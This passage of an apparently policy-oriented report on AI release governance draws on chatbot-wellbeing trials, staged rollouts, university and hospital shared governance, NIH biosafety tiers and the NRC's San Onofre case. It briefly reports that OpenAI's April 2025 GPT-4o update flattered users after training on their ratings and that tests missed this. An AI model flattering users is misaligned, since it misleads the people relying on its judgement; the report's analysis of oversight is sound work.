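A trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) dealt with part of this problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also assigned participants to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine groups of about 109 people each. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being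 on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that each participant received $100 and that the researchers registered their questions in advance.

In the trial, personal conversations with ChatGPT made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to reduce their emotional dependence on it. The voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This last finding attracts the most concern but has the weakest support, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT. Everyone in the trial used it, so the trial could compare kinds of use but could not show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier than not using it.

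Researchers have created a group unexposed to social media by paying people to stop using it. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, which improved their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with a control group. In a later trial with nearly 20,000 Facebook users, one group stayed off the site for the six weeks before the 2020 election and the other for only one week. Those who stayed off longer scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. Detecting an effect that small takes about 4,400 people per group.

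These are among the best studies of a product that nearly everyone already uses, but a company could not use them to approve an update. They measure the effect of Facebook as a whole, after years of use, on volunteers willing to quit for money. Participants also knew which group they were in. And a person who quits on their own still has friends who use Facebook, so the trials can't measure what the product does to a whole community.

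Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, paid them 40 dollars a week, and blocked more than 30 AI assistants on their browsers, for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than one day did. People also saw others in person more, although they worked about as much as before. The effect on loneliness was still present two weeks after they regained access to AI.

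This is stronger evidence than a correlation between use and loneliness, and it is striking because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. However, the trial found no significant change in emotional state or general well-being. Its groups had just over 300 people each, well below the 1,600 that the simple formula gives for an effect this size. Repeated surveys made up for some of the difference, but only 442 people answered the final one. Small trials that find a small effect also often overestimate it.

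In the trial, the time people spent on AI each day did not predict who benefited from stopping, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. This casts doubt on the idea that more use simply means more harm. If the finding about account age holds up, a short test on new users would tend to underestimate the effect.

### When a small test finds no harm

A product manager could reasonably argue that a harm nobody can find may not exist, and some trials do find no harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day experiment in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and a follow-up found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

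But with about 92 people in each group, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 0.4 standard deviations, four times the effect Zhao and colleagues estimated. The experiment is evidence against a large effect over three weeks, but it would usually miss a small one.

The product manager still has a point, because the same reasoning could block almost any release. A test too small to detect a harm would also miss a benefit of similar size, and a new model might make fewer people suicidal. Statistical tests cannot prove that no harm exists, even if critics demand that proof.

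The two sides could at least agree to report the largest harm that a test has not ruled out. Suppose a trial of the imaginary assistant finds no average loss, but its margin of error allows a loss of up to $40 per user each year. With 400 million users, the total could reach $16 billion a year. If the trial had ruled out any loss above 10 cents, the limit would be $40 million, and the finding of no harm would be much more reassuring. An approver can weigh either figure, though how such uncertainty should affect the level of approval is partly a matter of values.

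### Staged release with a held-back group

After a limited release, a company with hundreds of millions of users can run a test that no research team could run beforehand. It gives the new version to one random group and keeps another on the old version. Two groups of 1.07 million people each would together make up only 0.27% of 800 million users. If the new model raised the rate of suicidal indicators by a tenth, about 160 more people in the test group would show them each week, compared with 120,000 more after a full release.

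To measure a small harm by releasing a model to some users first, a developer has to choose those users at random. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to Business and Pro subscribers before cheaper Plus accounts, but people who pay more probably differ from other customers in many ways, so a difference between the groups may not come from the model. A staged launch like this can limit the damage from an obvious fault but may not reveal much about a subtle one.

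The company also needs to look for harm, which OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update did not do. To find a slow harm, it would have to keep the groups on different models for months, which means running an old model and denying some users an improvement. Most people in the test group would not have agreed to a safety experiment. The company could leave out teenagers and users who have shown distress, but the results would then miss some of the people most at risk.

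To measure harm to non-users, a company could randomise whole towns or workplaces and survey people there whether or not they use the product. People in one town tend to resemble each other, so each additional person surveyed there adds less information. Compared with randomising individuals, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people surveyed per town and ρ is the correlation between them. With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of 0.001, the company would need about twice as many people. It would also struggle to keep a town unexposed when residents could use a competitor's model.

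### Early indicators and monitoring

Companies can get earlier evidence of a harm by measuring something common that tends to precede it. One candidate is users' attachment to the model. A survey of a few thousand people could detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations in how sad they feel when a conversation ends, whereas detecting a change in suicidal indicators might take millions of people.

An early indicator is useful only if it predicts the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that actual harm generally became more common as signs of attachment, dependence or vulnerability became more severe. This is encouraging, but the same AI system rated both the warning signs and the harm from the same transcripts, so errors in its ratings could have produced the correlation. Companies could test indicators better by regularly surveying consenting users for a year.

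Staff who monitor a model after release need a stable measure to compare results over time. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its later figures might not be comparable with its earlier ones, because it keeps revising its definitions. It could solve much of this problem by also applying each new definition to a sample of old conversations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months. This may be outsiders' first chance to follow a regular series.

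The choice of figures will matter. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI said in its first report on teenagers that they spent an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is reassuring about the typical teenager, but less so about the under 2% who used it for more than three hours without a break.

### Stopping rules fixed in advance

Before it sees any results, a company should decide which result would make it stop the release. In the staged release above, about 1,600 people in the old-model group would show suicidal indicators in a week. If the models were equally safe, the two groups would differ by more than 111 people only 5% of the time. OpenAI could promise to withdraw the new model if at least 112 more people showed these indicators in the new-model group than in the old-model group. If the new model actually raised the number by 10%, this rule would miss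 the increase about 20% of the time.

The rule must also specify when staff will check the data. If they check ten times as the data accumulate and stop at the first apparently significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Medical trials avoid this by using stricter limits for early checks, and a company could do the same while still stopping at once for an obvious disaster.

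Without a rule, an executive who wants the launch could respond to 130 extra cases by asking for another week of data or deciding that the detector was unreliable. Either response might be sensible. But if the company had already agreed to withdraw the model at 112, the executive would have to overrule that decision openly and explain why.

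## Shared governance in universities and hospitals

University and hospital boards are responsible for work they cannot easily judge. A trustee who made her career in property may not know whether a chemistry course is sound, and a hospital director may have no clinical experience. Directors of AI companies have a similar problem with safety tests. Many universities and hospitals use shared governance, which defines which decisions the professionals make, which the board makes, and which they make together.

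### What belongs to the faculty and what to the board

The *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities* (1966) is the main American guidance on shared governance in universities. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) wrote it with two other organisations, one representing institutions and the other representing governing boards. The statement has no legal force. Only the AAUP formally adopted it, while the other two commended it to their members.

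Under the Statement, the board has final authority over the institution but should limit its use of that authority. The weight of each group's view depends on that group's responsibility for the matter being decided.

| Mainly the faculty | Faculty, president and board together | Mainly the board |
|---|---|---|
| Courses and teaching methods, research, degree requirements, appointments and tenure | Long-range plans, buildings, budget priorities, the choice of a president | The endowment, raising money, making sure the institution publishes its policies |

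The faculty has a share in governance because of its expertise. The Statement argues that scholars in a field have "the chief competence for judging the work of their colleagues".

The board or president can still overrule the faculty on these subjects, but should do so only in exceptional circumstances and must tell the faculty why. The faculty should then have a chance to reconsider and reply. For appointments and tenure, the reasons must be compelling and stated in detail. A bad reason is then harder to use, because a trustee who simply dislikes a professor has to write down something that the professor's colleagues can check. A determined board can still get its way, since the Statement provides no appeal to anyone above the board.

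Suppose a group of biologists wants to offer a new degree in marine genetics. They draft the courses and requirements, and the faculty's elected senate endorses the plan. The president considers whether the university can pay for it, then takes the plan and any dissenting faculty views to the board, which makes the final decision.

If the board thinks the courses are weak, it needs exceptional grounds to refuse the degree, and the biologists can respond to its criticism. If the university can't afford the laboratories, the board can refuse more freely, because the Statement allows budgets to limit what the faculty gets. A board could therefore avoid an argument about academic quality by calling its objection financial. Once the degree exists, the faculty decides which students have earned it, though the board could presumably close the programme later under its final authority.

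### How universities divide authority in practice

AAUP (2021) surveyed the leader of the faculty senate or a similar body at each of 585 four-year institutions, and 396 (68%) replied. The leaders graded 29 kinds of decision on a five-point scale, based on what happened on campus before the pandemic rather than what the written rules required.

| Level | How the decision is made |
|---|---|
| Administrative dominance | Administrators decide almost alone, and the faculty generally has no influence |
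| Administrative primacy | Both groups take part, but administrators normally prevail if they disagree |
| Joint authority | Both groups have equal influence |
| Faculty primacy | Both groups take part, but the faculty normally prevails if they disagree |
| Faculty dominance | The faculty decides almost alone |

Faculty had primacy or dominance over individual grades at 99.1% of institutions, over a department's curriculum at 76%, and over the creation of new programmes at 31%. Administrators dominated budget decisions at 63.3% of institutions. A university's biologists would therefore usually control the courses in an existing degree but not the decision to start a new one, even though both require much the same knowledge of biology. Expertise alone does not explain who decides, because a new programme also costs money and affects other departments.

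Faculty leaders gave these grades, and administrators might have graded the same decisions differently. The researchers also left out 15 institutions where administrators chaired every committee and nobody could speak for the faculty, which may have made faculty authority look slightly stronger than it is. The survey does not measure how often boards overrule professors, because its scale compares the faculty only with administrators. The researchers chose this design because faculty leaders seldom deal with the board separately.

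### Nursing councils

In *From Bedside to Boardroom*, Robert Hess traces the name "shared governance" in nursing to a 1978 proposal that adapted university faculty governance to hospitals. Nurses had professional training and standards, but managers wrote their procedures and budgets, often without consulting them.

Tim Porter-O'Grady, a nurse and consultant, became the best-known advocate of the model. He and Sharon Finnigan piloted it at St. Joseph's Hospital in Atlanta in the 1980s, according to *Shared Governance*, an account of a later programme at Hartford Hospital. In the most common version, councils of nurses and managers handle subjects such as clinical practice, quality and education, and a coordinating council brings their decisions together. Councils may cover a single ward (a "unit"), a department or the whole organisation. At Tower Health, an American hospital group, each nursing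 unit has at least one council that includes at least 20% of the unit's clinical staff, and a hospital-wide council oversees the system.

Managers keep some decisions for themselves. One hospital's guide, *Shared Governance 2022* (2022), reserves decisions about regulatory requirements, immediate safety concerns, hiring, pay and staffing for the hospital's leaders.

Suppose nurses on a surgical ward want to hand over patients at the bedside instead of in an office, so that patients can correct mistakes. A large hospital in Riyadh had a route for such proposals, which Hamdan and Jaafar (2024), in *The Impact of Shared Governance Model's Implementation on Professional Governance Perceptions*, describe:

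1. A nurse takes the idea to the ward's council, which has between 5 and 12 clinical nurses as members. The head nurse may attend but cannot vote.
2. If the council agrees, it submits an "idea for improvement" under bylaws that apply to every ward. A proposal like this one would naturally go to the hospital's practice council, whose members are clinical nurses under a senior nurse manager.
3. A leadership council, headed by the chief nursing officer, coordinates the hospital-wide councils.

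Hospitals differ in whether the nurses' vote is binding. Golz, Schmitt and Körner (2026) argue in *Shared Governance as an Interprofessional Decision-Making System in Hospitals* that many hospitals set up councils without defining their authority. A council may then learn that its decision was only a recommendation when managers overturn it, which frustrates members and leaves nobody clearly accountable. A council of nurses also can't easily change a procedure that doctors have to follow, and Hess warns that nurse-only models can become ineffective.

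### Measuring who controls which decisions

A hospital can have many councils and still leave every important choice to managers. To detect this, Hess developed the Index of Professional Nursing Governance, a survey in which nurses report who controls particular decisions. His original version had 86 questions. The 50-question version that Hamdan and Jaafar used covers personnel, information, resources, participation in committees, clinical practice and goals. Nurses score each question from 1 (managers only) to 5 (staff nurses only), with 3 meaning equal control.

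| Total score | Category |
|---|---|
| 50–100 | Traditional governance: managers make most decisions |
| 101–200 | Shared governance |
| 201–250 | Self-governance: nurses make most decisions |

The total score doesn't show how control is divided on any particular matter. A hospital would score 150 if nurses and managers shared all 50 matters equally, and also if nurses alone controlled 25 and managers alone controlled the other 25. The threshold for "shared" governance is also low. If managers made every decision with some input from nurses, the hospital would score 100 and count as traditional, but equal control over just one matter would raise the score to 101 and the hospital would count as "shared". Anyone who used a similar index at an AI company would need to look at the answer for release decisions separately.

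Hess's early results showed why measurement was necessary. Nurses reported significantly more control in two of three shared governance hospitals than in traditional ones, but not in the third. In his larger study of 11 hospitals, control over personnel, including hiring, promotion and pay, best distinguished shared governance hospitals from the rest. *Shared Governance 2022* reserves most of these decisions for managers, so two hospitals may both use the term "shared governance" but divide power quite differently.

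### Effects on staff and patients

The Riyadh study is one of the few randomised trials. Hamdan and Jaafar divided 440 nurses into two groups and encouraged one to join the new councils. Eight months later, that group scored significantly higher on all six parts of the index, while the other group had not changed. However, the hospital had set up a council in every nursing unit, so the trial mainly tested the effect of encouraging nurses to take part, not the effect of having councils. It measured how much control nurses thought they had, but not whether patients did better.

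Most other studies use weaker designs. *Outcomes of professional governance in nursing* (Lancaster, Vizgirda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 2014 and 2024. Two were randomised trials, while 22 were cross-sectional, meaning that they measured governance and outcomes at the same time. The reviewers concluded that professional governance improves outcomes, but cross-sectional studies cannot establish cause. A short-staffed hospital, for example, may have both poor care and weak councils because it has too few nurses to look after patients and attend meetings.

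*Shared Governance Models*, a 2004 review by Anthony, found mixed results in studies that followed hospitals over time. In one hospital, annual nurse turnover fell from 19% to 6% in the three years after it introduced councils, but the study had no comparison hospital, so the local job market could explain the fall. One comparison of similar units found lower turnover under shared governance. Another found more conflict between colleagues after six months, and no difference in job satisfaction or in nurses' intention to leave after six or 18 months. A third study compared 16 units in five hospitals and found that nurses on the shared governance units were more satisfied but less likely to stay.

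The evidence that shared governance benefits patients is weaker. *Effect of Shared Governance on Nurse-Sensitive Indicator and Satisfaction Outcomes* reports that shared governance did significantly better than traditional governance on 5 of 20 outcomes in American hospitals, four concerning nurses' satisfaction and one concerning patients' satisfaction. With 20 comparisons, one favourable result could easily be due to chance. Golz and colleagues cite studies that link shared governance to better ratings of quality and safety, but describe the evidence as largely observational.

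Porter-O'Grady wrote in *Overview* (2004) that existing research showed little negative about shared governance. Anthony's review, in the same journal issue, does not support such a favourable reading. Porter-O'Grady also called for longer studies of costs and patient care, which the field still lacks. An AI company could reasonably expect councils to make staff feel more involved, but this research gives it little reason to expect safer releases.

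### How far the model fits AI companies

Whatever its effect on morale, the university rule on overruling would change how an AI company makes decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles a nursing council that can only recommend. Under the university rule, the group's view on whether safeguards work would normally prevail. An executive could overrule it only in exceptional cases, and would have to give written reasons that the group could answer before the release.

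Written reasons might have helped with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. If the product team had been required to tell the doubtful testers that it was relying on users' ratings, the testers could have replied that such ratings reward flattery. OpenAI might have launched the update anyway, but whoever approved it would have seen the strongest objection.

A company should probably apply the rule more strictly to going ahead with a release than to stopping one, because a mistaken release can be harder to undo than a delay. An executive could stop a launch immediately and explain later, but would have to give reasons before proceeding over an objection.

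Joint decisions also need a rule for deadlock. On the AAUP scale, it is clear who prevails in a disagreement under "primacy" but not under "joint authority". Anthropic's safety policy also lacks a rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The safest default is not to release the model until both agree.

Professors can object with less fear for their jobs than an AI company's safety staff. About 87% of the institutions in the population the AAUP surveyed have a tenure system, and the 1966 Statement calls for joint action on dismissals as well as appointments. Giving OpenAI's advisory group primacy would achieve little if its members, who serve one-year terms, could lose their places for using it. The company would also need to protect them, perhaps by requiring the board's consent to remove a member.

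The analogy is weakest when decisions differ in danger, because universities and hospitals divide authority mainly by subject. Proposals for a poetry course and a course on growing dangerous bacteria both go to the faculty first. An AI company that copied this arrangement might leave all changes to a model's manner with one team, whether the change altered a greeting or affected the judgement of 500 million people. Genetic research and nuclear power are closer precedents for sorting work by danger. Expertise is also only part of what a release decision requires. Testers can estimate how often a model will give dangerous help, but their training does not qualify them to decide how much danger the public should accept.

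Most of the people a release might harm are on neither the safety team nor the board. Students and patients have limited power in shared governance too. The 1966 Statement acknowledged that students had no significant voice in running universities, and discussed their role only in a closing note. But professors and nurses meet the people their decisions affect, and can hear their complaints. A job applicant who loses out to someone with an AI-written application may never know which company to complain to. Dividing authority between a company's staff and its directors would give that applicant no say, so someone from outside the company would have to share in the decision.

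## Approval tiers in genetic research and nuclear power

American rules on genetic research and nuclear power divide authority by how much harm the work could do, whereas universities and hospitals mostly divide it by subject. A scientist can start some genetic experiments without telling anyone, but needs a national agency's consent for others. A nuclear plant's operator can make many changes without asking, but needs the regulator's approval for any that could undermine the plant's safety analysis. Both systems depend on someone putting each piece of work in the right tier.

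### The NIH guidelines on genetic research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Its guidelines cover research with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources, and similar synthetic molecules. An institution that takes NIH money for this research must follow the guidelines in all such work, including projects funded by others. If it doesn't, NIH can cut its funding or require it to get NIH approval before starting projects.

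The April 2024 edition of the NIH Guidelines for genetic research (NIH, 2024) sorts experiments by who must approve them and when. Each institution must have a biosafety committee of at least five people who together can judge the risks.

| Level | Who must agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Nobody, and the scientist need not register the work | Buying genetically modified mice |
| Notice | The scientist registers the work as it starts, and the committee reviews it afterwards | Creating a genetically modified mouse that needs only the lowest containment |
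| Local approval | The committee, before the work starts | Adding a gene to the yellow fever virus |
| Local and national approval | The committee and NIH's Office of Science Policy | Putting the gene for botulinum toxin into a bacterium |
| Local approval and the NIH director's approval | The committee and the director, after at least 15 days of public comment | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it, if it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally |

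Work in a sixth category, putting such genetic material into people, requires the committee's approval and every other authorisation that applies, such as a regulator's.

The scientist in charge makes the first assessment, starting from a list that sorts microbes into four risk groups. Microbes in Risk Group 1 do not cause disease in healthy adults, while those in Risk Group 4 are likely to cause serious or lethal disease that usually has no treatment. The scientist then considers how the experiment will use the microbe, since growing a virus in a dish is safer than infecting animals with it. Work with a toxin needs national approval if the dose that kills half the animals in a test is below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, or 7 millionths of a gram for a 70-kilogram animal.

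Whether an experiment needs the highest level of approval depends on how far the harm could spread and whether it could be reversed, as well as how severe it would be. Under the guidelines, adding a gene to the Ebola virus, which is in the most dangerous category, Risk Group 4, needs only the local committee's approval, although the work must take place in the highest containment and other federal rules apply. An experiment on a much milder microbe can need the director's approval if it would make the microbe resistant to an important drug. This is probably because laboratories already know how to contain Ebola, whereas drug resistance that escaped could make a treatment ineffective everywhere.

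Some of the finer rules deal with problems that AI companies also face:

- *Repeats.* An experiment equivalent to one the director has already approved can skip the director. But NIH decides whether it is equivalent, and only if there are no substantive differences and no relevant new information. OpenAI's framework has a similar exemption for repeat releases, but the company applies it to itself.
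- *Combinations.* Scientists and committees must consider whether genetic sequences could be more dangerous together than separately. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 apparently went wrong through such a combination.
- *Overlaps.* If an experiment fits one of the three categories for national approval or human gene transfer and also a lower one, the stricter rules apply. But if it fits both the exempt category and the ordinary category for local approval, it is exempt. A scientist who wrongly believes that an exemption applies can therefore avoid the committee altogether.

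NIH acknowledges that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process". It also assigns biological agents to risk groups by their effect on a healthy adult, without accounting for pregnancy, existing illness or a weak immune system. An AI company that tested a model only on typical users would similarly miss risks to more vulnerable users.

### Changes to the NIH system in 2025 and 2026

NIH first made the committees more open. In March 2025, it announced that institutions would have to publish the minutes of committee meetings, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that the requirement took effect on 1 June, when NIH also began publishing the committees' membership. Outsiders can now look up what a committee approved, but the minutes don't cover experiments that were never submitted to it.

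A larger change began in September 2025, when NIH (2025) launched an overhaul of its biosafety rules. It published a draft replacement for the guidelines in August 2026, took comments until 19 October and planned to issue the final policy that autumn. The draft would extend the rules to natural microbes that cause human disease, which matter just as much if they escape, and would remove genetically modified plants from the rules.

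The draft would move some decisions down a level. At present the whole committee must review each experiment that needs its approval. Under the draft, one member or a small group could approve listed kinds of low-risk work on the committee's behalf, such as research with well-understood cell lines (NIH, 2026). Committees could also relax containment for Risk Group 2 microbes on their own. For microbes in Risk Group 3 or 4, NIH would still decide the first request, after which the local committee could approve the same arrangement again.

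NIH would also sort accidents by danger. An institution could handle a mouse bite in a low-risk laboratory itself but would have to report any incident at the two highest containment levels to NIH. It would also have to report any failure to get the committee's approval, however safe the experiment was. This matches David Schizer's principle, from the Musk trial, that skipping a safety review is a failure in itself. Institutions would have to publish every incident report, even those they don't have to send to NIH.

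### The nuclear rule on changes to a plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each nuclear plant based on a safety report that describes the plant, the accidents that could happen and how the plant would withstand them. Plants change constantly over decades of operation, and a regulation dating from 1962, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which changes need the NRC's approval first.

The operator must apply to amend its licence if a change would alter the technical limits written into the licence, or if it meets any one of eight criteria. According to the text in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, these are whether the change would:

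1. cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident in the safety report would happen
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
5. make a new type of accident possible
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the safety report
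7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
8. depart from the methods of calculation on which the safety report relies.

A new valve would meet the first criterion if it made a pipe more likely to burst, and the third if it let more radioactive steam escape after a burst.

When NRC staff revised the rule in 1999, they defined a "minimal" increase in an accident's consequences as one that uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the radiation dose already calculated for the accident and the regulatory limit. The new dose must also stay within any lower guideline for that kind of accident. For example, if the safety report gives a dose of 50 millisieverts and the limit is 250, the gap is 200, so the operator may raise the calculated dose by 20, to 70, without asking the NRC. If the guideline for that accident is 60, the operator may raise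 the dose only to 60.

The gap shrinks with each change, because the operator measures the next one from the updated safety report, so the second change could add only 18 millisieverts. But ten such changes would raise the dose from 50 to about 180 if no lower guideline applied, even though each counted as minimal. In 1999 the NRC's advisory committee said that the 10% figure lacked sufficient justification, although staff and the industry both accepted it. The committee also wanted a fuller discussion of incremental changes. An AI company that updates a model every few weeks would face the same problem. It could compare each update with the last version that senior approvers examined, rather than with the version before it, so that small changes couldn't add up unnoticed.

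An operator's staff first screen a proposed change to see whether it could affect anything that matters in the safety report. If it could, they evaluate it in writing against the rule's eight criteria. They keep the evaluation on file and send the NRC a summary of their changes at least every two years. A typical reactor had about 475 screenings a year but only about five evaluations, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). Across the country, that came to about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year, far more than the regulator could have approved one by one.

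An NRC guide that took effect on 11 June 2026 allows operators to use an industry method, based more on estimates of risk, as an alternative to the eight criteria, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*.

### San Onofre

The San Onofre plant in California had two working reactors whose steam generators were wearing out. A steam generator is a heat exchanger about 20 metres tall, in which thousands of thin tubes carry hot water from the reactor, and the heat turns other water into steam. The tubes also keep radioactive material in. The plant's operator, Southern California Edison, expected to spend about $680 million replacing the generators and ordered new ones from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries.

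Edison told the NRC in 2006 that it would make the replacement under 10 CFR 50.59. The new generators were similar in size to the old ones but had 377 more tubes each, and Edison had changed several other design features. In its screening, Edison found that only three changes needed a full evaluation, all of them to methods of calculation. Edison therefore marked the first seven criteria "not applicable" and answered "no" to the eighth. It concluded that the replacement did not need the NRC's approval, except for some related changes to the plant's technical limits.

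On 31 January 2012, less than a year after Edison finished installing the new generators in Unit 3, a tube leaked and operators shut the reactor down. More than 100 tubes had worn badly from rubbing against one another, and eight failed pressure tests. Unit 2, which was already closed for refuelling, also had unexpected wear. Edison proposed restarting Unit 2 at reduced power, but in June 2013 it announced that both reactors would close permanently.

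The leak itself did almost no harm to the public. Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, or one two-millionth of the annual limit. The worn tubes could have been much more dangerous if other equipment had failed and put them under greater pressure.

#### Whether Edison classified the change correctly

Edison said in 2012 that it had properly reviewed the design changes under the rule, and that such changes were common in replacement generators, according to Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report*. Its choice of procedure was normal. The inspector general counted 53 plants that had replaced their steam generators under the rule since 1989, and six that had done so after a licence amendment.

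NRC inspectors had looked at Edison's paperwork in 2009 and found nothing wrong. The inspector general later found "no assurance" that they had reached the right conclusion. Edison's screening had left out at least 14 changes in the methods used to test the new design, and some of its conclusions lacked enough support. Some of the resulting questions could no longer be answered from the available information. The NRC Office of the Inspector General did not itself decide whether Edison had needed an amendment, and senior NRC officials told its investigators different things:

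- The leader of the team that inspected the plant after the leak thought an amendment had not been necessary, but accepted that the team had checked only a sample and might have missed something.
- The acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he could not tell, because of possible gaps in what Edison had screened.
- A former deputy head of the regional office thought Edison should have asked for an amendment. He believed that the design was fundamentally flawed and that the NRC would not have approved it.

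In *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, published in March 2015, NRC managers defended the classification and wrote that Edison's conclusion was consistent with the rule (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). They found a minor violation, because Edison had not properly justified its switch from one computer program to another. The NRC rated a more serious violation, the failure to check the design, as having low to moderate safety significance. A design error had made conditions inside the generators harsher than expected, and the tubes vibrated. Edison could not have considered the error when it applied the eight criteria, because nobody had recognised it.

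Dapas ran the regional office that carried out the 2009 inspection, so this was not an independent verdict. But the argument about the cause is strong, because even if Edison had listed all 14 missing changes, it might still have relied on the same wrong calculations and reached the same answer.

That does not settle whether the NRC should have reviewed the replacement. An application for an amendment would have brought in NRC specialists and given the public a chance to request a hearing. The specialists might have found the error, as the former deputy believed, or they might have accepted Mitsubishi's figures, and no evidence can now show which they would have done.

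The case exposes a weakness in any system that sorts changes by their expected effects. An engineer who mistakes a flawed design for a sound one will also underestimate its risk and classify the change as minor. OpenAI had this problem with the GPT-4o update, because its tests missed the flattery and so gave nobody a reason to send the update to a higher level for approval.

One remedy is to base the tier partly on facts that do not depend on the safety analysis, such as the size of the change. Replacing a major component could then require approval even if the operator's calculations showed no added risk. The NRC decided to keep its rule, which disregards the size and complexity of a change, but its staff planned to update inspection procedures to flag major changes that might need expert review before the plant restarted. This is a reasonable compromise because it brings in outside experts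 without making every large replacement wait for a licence amendment.

### Who classifies the work and who checks

In both systems, the people who want to do the work classify it first. The systems differ more in what happens next.

| | Genetic research | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| First classification | The scientist in charge | The operator's staff |
| Second opinion | The local committee, for any work that is registered | The operator's own reviewers |
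| Doubtful cases | The committee can ask NIH to rule on drug resistance, and consult it on other public health concerns | The operator decides, or applies for an amendment |
| Outside check | NIH, mainly through incident reports and its power over funding | NRC inspectors, who check a sample |
| Work with the least checking | Exempt experiments | Changes that the operator screens out |

Institutions can make the research system safer by adding a rule for doubtful cases. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells scientists to register an experiment if they are unsure which category it belongs to. Registering may only mean filling in a form, and it lets someone with no stake in the experiment correct the classification. The rule does not help when a scientist is confident in a wrong classification.

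A nuclear operator gets less outside help at the start. At San Onofre, a board inside the plant reviewed the evaluations, but it reported to plant management. NRC inspectors came every three years. In 2009, a team of three examined 8 evaluations, 15 changes that Edison had screened out and 12 other modifications. If San Onofre was close to the national average, its two reactors would have produced about 30 evaluations and 2,850 screenings in three years. The inspectors would have seen about a quarter of the evaluations but only one in 190 screenings.

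Inspectors choose the changes that seem most important, so their sample is better than a random one. But they rely partly on the operator's descriptions to choose, so they can easily miss a change that the operator has wrongly called trivial. At San Onofre, even choosing the right package wasn't enough. The inspector who led the review of the steam generators spent two or three days on them, and it was only about his second inspection of this kind. He later said that with more experience he might have probed further.

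The NRC also neglected the paperwork that operators sent in. The inspector general checked the latest safety report updates from 21 operators and found that staff had reviewed only five of them within the NRC's 90-day deadline. Nine had waited more than a year. Only two of the reviews referred to the operator's list of changes made without approval. Two of the responsible managers said they treated the work as a low priority.

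An auditor of AI releases should therefore check some of the changes that a company has classed as minor, choosing some of them at random. Random selection would also help the auditor estimate how often the company gets the tier wrong. If an auditor checked 300 randomly chosen minor updates and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1%.

### What differs for AI companies

Biologists and nuclear engineers have measures of danger that their fields accept. A microbe has a risk group, a toxin has a lethal dose and a radiation leak has a dose in millirem. People still argue about how to apply these measures, as San Onofre shows, but they share the same number or list. OpenAI's thresholds for biology and hacking are an attempt at something similar, though each AI company writes its own thresholds. There is no accepted unit for how much an assistant weakens its users' judgement.

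The nuclear rule also depends on a detailed description of the plant that the operator can check any change against. An AI developer cannot describe a model nearly as fully, because it discovers many of the model's abilities and behaviors by testing. The criterion of "a new type of accident" is therefore harder to apply to a model than to a nuclear plant.

Both fields have an outside body that can refuse. The NRC can turn down a license amendment, and NIH can withhold approval or money. American AI developers mostly classify their own releases under policies they can rewrite. An executive who is unsure whether a release needs the board's approval has no body like NIH to ask for a ruling.

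The incentives differ as well. Edison had strong financial reasons to get the design right, but it still failed and lost two reactors and the benefit of an expensive project. When an AI assistant makes a mistake that costs each user a few dollars, the company loses little or nothing. It therefore has less reason to look for the mistake, and no leak will reveal it.

Neither system was built for harm of that kind. The first six nuclear criteria concern accidents and malfunctions, and the NIH levels mostly concern microbes and toxins that could escape or injure someone. Nuclear regulation does limit small exposures, to 100 millirem a year for a member of the public, but this works because staff can measure or calculate radiation long before anyone falls ill. San Onofre's tubes also wore out gradually, and routine testing found the wear in Unit 2 because engineers knew what to measure.

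The NIH rule on drug resistance is more useful for AI, because resistance can spread slowly through a population and no one can predict how many people it will harm. NIH doesn't require an estimate of that harm. It sends an experiment to the director based on what the scientist proposes to do, if the result could make a disease harder to control. An AI company could likewise list kinds of change that need sign-off at a higher level even when the tests look good, such as training a model on its users' approval.

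## Setting release tiers by severity and spread

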